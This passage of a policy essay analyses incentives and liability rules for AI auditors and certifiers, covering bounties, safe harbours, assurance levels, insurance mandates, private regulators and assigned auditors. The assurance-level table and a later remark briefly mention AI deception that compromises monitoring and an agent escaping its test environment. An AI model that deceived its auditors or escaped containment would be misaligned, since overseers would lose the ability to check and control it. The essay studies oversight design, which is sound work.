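| Pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave well when their auditor is rigorous, so a rigorous auditor has nobody to catch. Only the last scheme makes rigor the better choice. In general, if lenient auditors never catch anyone, the payment must be larger than the profit an auditor gives up by being rigorous.

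Bova et al. then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that mostly copied their more successful peers. Under the bounty, auditors became lenient and companies stayed unsafe. Under the scheme that takes money back, many but not all auditors became rigorous, partly because a rigorous auditor can lose money when companies are unsafe regardless of what it does. If it oversees two such companies, it has only a 36 per cent chance of catching both and keeping its payment. A much larger payment would solve this, but it would also lead auditors to slow down companies whose work carried little risk.

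Damages are similar to taking the money back, since the auditor pays for what it missed. In this model, a lawsuit that reliably took more than 1 unit from a lenient auditor would also make rigor the better choice. But the rigorous auditor would still lose 1 unit and eventually leave the business. Liability therefore works better if somebody also pays enough for good audits.

The model is less helpful for understanding client pressure because it assigns companies to auditors, so they cannot look for a lenient one. It also assumes that audits are compulsory and that the government finds out about missed failures. The benefits were weaker with ten AI companies than with fifty, which matters because few companies build the most advanced AI systems.

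### Certificates that protect the developer

Some early proposals, including the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, would have let developers use a certificate as a complete defence in court. Critics can argue that this would create demand for lenient certifiers. Suppose a developer with a safe model expects $1 million in claims, and one with a dangerous model expects $100 million. If the same certificate would block all of those claims, the developer of the dangerous model would pay up to a hundred times more for it, and would have more reason to choose a lenient certifier.

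Experience with other certificates supports the argument indirectly. Factories in Gujarat needed audit reports to satisfy the law, and some bought them for less than taking the measurements would cost. Langenbucher also cites research in which companies' internal teams showed an interest in "plausible deniability", or being able to say later that they did not know about a problem. Neither example involves a defence against claims by injured people, so the size of the effect is a guess.

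How rigorous certifiers are should depend heavily on how much legal protection a certificate gives the developer. If it gives a complete defence, the court may never examine how good the certificate was. SB 813 as enacted makes an audit relevant but not conclusive, so the victim's lawyer can question the auditor about skipped tests, and a flimsy audit could embarrass the developer. A rebuttable presumption also lets the victim challenge the certificate, though a victim without access to the developer's records may be unable to rebut it.

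A certifier's rigor also depends on its own liability. If the law protected developers but not certifiers, victims would sue the certifiers, and those with enough assets would have reason to be strict. Immunity for both would be the worst combination. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors but leave developers liable, so a developer would still benefit from an assessor that found dangerous faults before release.

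Legal protection might also encourage companies to undergo voluntary assessments they would otherwise avoid. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, suggests that states could offer it for this reason. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that the government set safety goals and license IVOs, which would write the detailed criteria and verify models against them. Models that fall below the standard would lose their verification, and IVOs that are no longer independent of industry would lose their licences. Fathom expects a "race to the top", in which customers prefer verified products and safety becomes a commercial advantage.

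Licensing would probably exclude obvious frauds. Competition on quality seems less likely, because customers can reward rigor only if they can recognise it, and the assessors Fathom interviewed say customers often can't. If each IVO writes its own criteria and developers choose their IVO, they can look for the one with the easiest criteria. The threat of losing a licence did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

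Fathom's plan would be stronger if the government repeated some of the IVOs' tests and published the results. Customers could then compare IVOs, and an IVO would risk its licence for careless work as well as for conflicts of interest.

### Which certifiers would be rigorous?

| Certifier | Bodily injury | Discrimination or financial loss | Misuse of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body with substantial assets | Strong reason for rigor | Regulators' fines matter more than lawsuits | No compulsory role |
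| Large audit firm | Strong reason for rigor within the agreed scope | Reputation matters more than lawsuits | Some reason for rigor, more to limit the scope |
| Small specialist | Depends on insurance and reputation | Little legal pressure | Little legal pressure |
| Auditor of procedures only | Little legal pressure | Little legal pressure | Little legal pressure |
| IVO licensed under the July FRONTIER Act | Ordinary liability, except for catastrophes | Mostly its licence and reputation | Mostly its licence if the result is a catastrophe |

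Notified bodies for medical devices have the strongest reasons to be rigorous, because regulators supervise them and injured patients can sue them, as TÜV's recent court losses in France show. But these reasons apply to a fairly small part of the AI market, which also includes hiring and credit models that seldom injure anyone physically.

Large audit firms also have enough money to be worth suing. They can cheaply reduce the risk of liability by agreeing to check only a developer's procedures, and judges have generally accepted such limits. The auditor may then do its job conscientiously while nobody outside the developer tests the model.

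Small specialist certifiers are the hardest to predict. A founder who hopes to build a lasting business may be stricter than any court would require, while another may sell quick approvals for as long as customers want them. The prospect of paying damages has little effect on which approach a founder takes.

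## Which liability rules have been proposed for AI certifiers?

Most proposals for improving AI certifiers rely mainly on measures other than liability. They would supervise certifiers more closely, require developers to buy insurance, have the government run the most sensitive tests, or let someone other than the developer choose the auditor. A good rule would give certifiers a reason to investigate thoroughly, compensate victims, keep enough auditors in business, and get certifiers to disclose what remains unknown. No single proposal does all of this, but several could be combined.

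### Accreditation and disclosure

Few scholars have proposed strict liability for AI certifiers, and Langenbucher thinks it would be a mistake. A certifier usually sees only the part of a system it needs to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model is biased, so another party could often prevent harm more cheaply. AI laws are also vague and change quickly, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance against them expensive. Under strict liability, a certifier might have to pay because it failed to guess a standard that regulators settled only later.

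Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that holding businesses strictly liable when their AI injures people would lead to more duplicate insurance. The people strict liability is meant to protect would be worse off if the extra expense exceeded the safety benefit. If certifiers were strictly liable too, they would need another policy for the same injuries.

Langenbucher would instead require certifiers to be accredited and to publish how they test. Accreditation would follow the EU's rules for notified bodies, which must be independent of the developer and its competitors and may not do consulting work that could compromise their judgement. New York City's bias auditors must also be independent, but they don't need a licence. Everyone could read the certifier's general methods and standards, and each client's published certificate or score would give the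 result without revealing how the client achieved it.

She accepts that this would force certifiers to disclose methods that set them apart from competitors, and that it might lock in immature standards, but she thinks certificates that nobody can interpret are worse. Developers could also train their systems to pass a published test, so certifiers would have to describe their methods but keep the test questions secret.

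Accreditation and disclosure do not compensate anyone, and accreditation does not guarantee honest reports. Gujarat's pollution auditors needed official approval, and many of them still filed false reports. Disclosure partly addresses this problem by letting customers see what a certifier does. It could also help victims bring negligence claims, which Langenbucher's argument against strict liability does not rule out. A victim could compare the certifier's published methods with the tests it actually ran.

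### Assurance levels and safe harbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* has a more detailed plan for making certificates accurate. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in cost and in what an audit could miss. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system, mostly from outside | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
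| AAL-2, moderate | Months of testing, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with full access | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

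In January 2026 the authors thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible within months and thought the two highest levels needed more research. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 don't reliably detect fraud, so a developer that deceived its auditors as thoroughly as PIP did would probably pass.

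The levels would also affect lawsuits. An auditor that promised only AAL-1 could argue that it never agreed to look for concealment, much as Underwriters Laboratories argued that it never agreed to test for asbestos. That seems fair if the limits are clear to everyone who relies on the certificate, but Langenbucher expects the public to read almost any AI certificate as approval of the whole product.

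*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "targeted safe harbors", meaning legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but it does not propose a standard of liability for careless auditors. The authors fear that without this protection, auditors, who have far less money than developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems. One example they give is a developer that sues over an honest report because it damaged the company's share price.

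The auditor's protection would be conditional, and a court could decide after the event whether the auditor had met the conditions. The proposal is also meant to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. However, a rule that left only the developer liable would close that gap and still leave victims with no one to collect from if the developer went bankrupt, as PIP did. A safer version would protect auditors from lawsuits by developers who dislike their findings, but not from lawsuits by people injured because an audit was careless.

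Another difficulty is that "best practices" for AI audits hardly exist yet, and auditors might follow a checklist just to keep their protection. The authors propose an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit. That would help, but the authors acknowledge that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors merely following checklists.

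### Insurers in place of hired certifiers

In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would take over the certifier's job, either examining the developer or hiring specialists to do it. It would have a financial reason to assess the developer accurately, because it would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it set the premium too high. It could also demand safety improvements as a condition of renewing the policy.

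Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want it to be safe. An AI system can hurt people who never chose to use it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a rigorous certificate.

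According to a post by the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer can also have better incentives than its clients. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant protects the neighbours too but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas a company that insures the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't burn. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

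The main practical objection is that insurers know too little about AI to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that insurers often cannot see which models a client runs or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS is a Washington think tank, and Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, sponsored the research. According to CSIS, American state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

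Insurers may also have reasons not to look for problems. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports, from its writer's experience at a cyber-insurance firm, that an insurer can face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it. TÜV faced a similar problem once its auditors had read PIP's purchase records.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, nuclear reactors and cyberattacks before they had much data on losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk, which would give developers a reason to let them inspect their systems. If a developer can't afford the premium, Weil thinks the system is working. That is convincing when the insurer has found a danger, but less so when it refuses to cover anyone because it doesn't understand the technology.

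An insurance mandate would also have to address captives, which are subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure its own risks. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. If the law were badly written, a developer could comply by using a captive, without putting any outsider's money at risk.

### Could insurers price a catastrophe?

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect rare, extreme risks, because an insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an AI disaster that would cause $100 billion in direct losses has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* mentions a scenario of that size, but the probability is invented for this example. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $300 million, roughly the cover OpenAI reportedly has, the insurer's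 expected loss is only $300,000 a year. The premium would therefore reflect 0.3 per cent of the total expected loss, even if the insurer estimated the probability perfectly.

Several proposals try to put more money behind the largest risks:

- Under America's Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear operator carries its own insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident at any of them exceeds it. CSIS describes a sketch of an AI version with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions and government support above that.
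- Trout (2024) would have developers pay a government insurance programme a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it used after adjusting for efficiency. A fee set this way would do little to reward careful testing.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance as collateral against a defined disaster and receive regular payments from the developer in return.

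Shared liability could also make developers watch one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares this arrangement to the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have set up. These firms compete for clients but have a common interest in preventing expensive mistakes. AI developers understand one another's technology better than most insurers do.

Weil also answers that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, make catastrophes less likely too. That is plausible for catastrophes involving a stolen model or an agent that escapes its test environment. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a developer could go years without testing whether its model could help build one, and its insurer would pay no extra claims as a result. Weil accepts that the government would have to keep monitoring such risks. He would also require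 insurers to publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which again raises the question of how to make assessors careful.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" resembles Fathom's plan, with competing private regulators in the role of the IVOs. As Weil describes it, developers must pay one of these regulators to oversee them. The regulators can change their technical rules much faster than a legislature can.

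Ball (2025) proposes a related voluntary plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, as judged by a government-authorised private body. In return, the law would protect them from tort claims when customers misused their models. Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom, wants several such bodies because nobody yet knows which approach works best. They would supervise whole companies because individual models change too often.

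Weil objects that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers did with rating agencies before 2008. The government could revoke lenient regulators' licences, but Weil thinks this would require the expertise that the government lacked and was relying on private regulators to provide. He adds that legal protection gives developers a reason to focus on earning the certificate rather than reducing the risk.

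CSIS replies that IVOs would be licensed and barred from owning shares in their clients, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. But a developer could still choose a lenient IVO. A better reply to Weil is that checking a sample of a regulator's tests takes less expertise than writing all the rules, so a fairly small government team might manage it.

States differ on how far a certificate should protect the developer. An Ohio bill would presume that a certified developer was not liable for the risks the certificate covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that there was intentional misconduct or that important information was misrepresented or concealed. The developer would keep its protection if the certifier was only careless. Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027, would give certificates some weight in court without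 shielding developers completely.

*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a position between Ball's and Weil's. Both contributed to it, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. It says the case for shielding developers from liability is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. It warns that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

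### Government testers

Some tests may be too sensitive or important to leave to a firm that wants repeat business. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves when the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

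Stein and colleagues want public bodies to do safety-critical tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors would examine governance and security, and would test models from the outside, all under public supervision. The government could appoint these auditors from a pool according to their expertise.

The researchers acknowledge that their comparison shows how governments divide the work but doesn't establish which division prevents the most harm. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when an agency delegates too much. Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts, and two crashes killed 346 people.

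Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so the staffing problem looks manageable, at least for testing a few large developers. Public testing is less promising as a source of compensation. A government may be immune from claims over its evaluators' judgements, so victims would still need a developer that could pay.

### Assigned auditors

A government that can't run the tests itself can still stop developers from choosing their own assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest. Even $10 million could pay for several audits at AAL-2.

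This idea has stronger evidence than the other proposals because of the Gujarat experiment, although the experiment tested assignment only together with other changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without depending on the developer, but does not choose one.

However, there may be too few qualified people to assign. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and a specialist in biological weapons may not be able to help with a cybersecurity test. The fund could address this by choosing at random among the firms qualified for each task. It would also need managers whom the developers could not replace, or the developers might still influence which firms get the work.

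### Capped negligence with compulsory insurance

The law could cap an auditor's liability for negligence, much as it does for shipowners, and require the auditor to carry enough insurance to pay up to the cap. Victims would get some compensation even if the developer was bankrupt, and the insurer would know the most it could lose. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" insurance, and a cap would specify how much.

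It is difficult to decide how high a liability cap should be. Suppose an auditor charges for an AAL-2 audit but does only AAL-1 work, which might save it about $500,000 on the estimates above. If this raises its chance of losing a lawsuit by one percentage point, the cap has to exceed $50 million before honest work is cheaper. If the chance rises by five points, the cap only has to exceed $10 million. According to CSIS, specialist AI insurance for businesses currently stops at $25 million to $50 million per client, so the higher cap might be barely insurable.

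Partnoy's objection to caps in financial markets applies here, because the same cap would cover a small failure and a disaster. $50 million would come to $125 each if it were divided among as many people as had potential claims over PIP implants. But they would get even less from an uncapped claim against an auditor with $1 million, and the developer would remain liable for the rest.

To keep the auditor careful, the insurer would also have to monitor the auditor's work or leave the auditor to pay a substantial part of each claim. Auditors could still avoid liability by promising to check less, unless the law required a minimum scope for each audit.

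### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Reason to look hard | Money for victims | Supply of auditors | Honesty about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation and disclosure | Moderate, if officials check the work | None directly | Some small firms may not qualify | Good for readers who understand the methods |
| Assurance levels with safe harbours | Depends on the oversight body | Possibly only from the developer | Good | The best of these options |
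| Compulsory insurance for developers | Strong for ordinary losses, weak for catastrophes | Good up to the policy limit | Depends on insurers | Poor unless insurers publish their assessments |
| Licensed private regulators | Weak if developers choose them | Less if the certificate shields the developer | Good | Varies between regulators |
| Government testers | No client to please, but possible political pressure | Often none from the government | Slow to build | Good, except where secrecy is necessary |
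| Assigned auditors | Strong if someone repeats some of the tests | None directly | Steady income, but few specialists | Good, since bad news does not lose a client |
| Capped negligence with insurance | Depends on the cap and the insurer | Up to the cap | Good if insurance is available | Encourages narrow promises |

Assigned auditors and compulsory insurance for developers would complement each other well. Assignment would give auditors a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on lawsuits, and insurance would provide most of the money if something went wrong. The auditor's own capped liability would then matter mainly when the developer's insurance ran out.

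### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about factual questions that research could settle, such as whether an outsider can recognise a good AI audit. Langenbucher doubts that current standards are clear enough for strict liability, while Weil thinks insurers can judge a developer from its safety tests and how it releases its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they don't, courts and insurers will also struggle to tell careful audits from careless ones.

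Experts also disagree about how quickly insurers will learn. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, and put the American cyber market at $16.6 billion. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify their clients' security.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that don't mention it. So insurers already cover a lot of AI risk, but have mostly not set a price for it. The company sells AI insurance, however, and some people in the industry consider its warnings a sales campaign. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with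 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found some threats that conventional private insurance does not cover at all.

Weil's proposal depends heavily on whether everyday precautions also prevent catastrophes. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also matter in a far worse incident. One case is weak evidence, but the national database of AI incidents that CSIS wants could show whether developers with few small failures also have fewer serious near misses.

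Nobody has shown how many auditors would leave the market if they were liable for negligence. *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors might refuse the riskiest work, but gives no figures. The plumbing association in the drainpipe case had no figures either. Getting quotes from insurers for different liability caps would be a cheap way to start estimating the effect.
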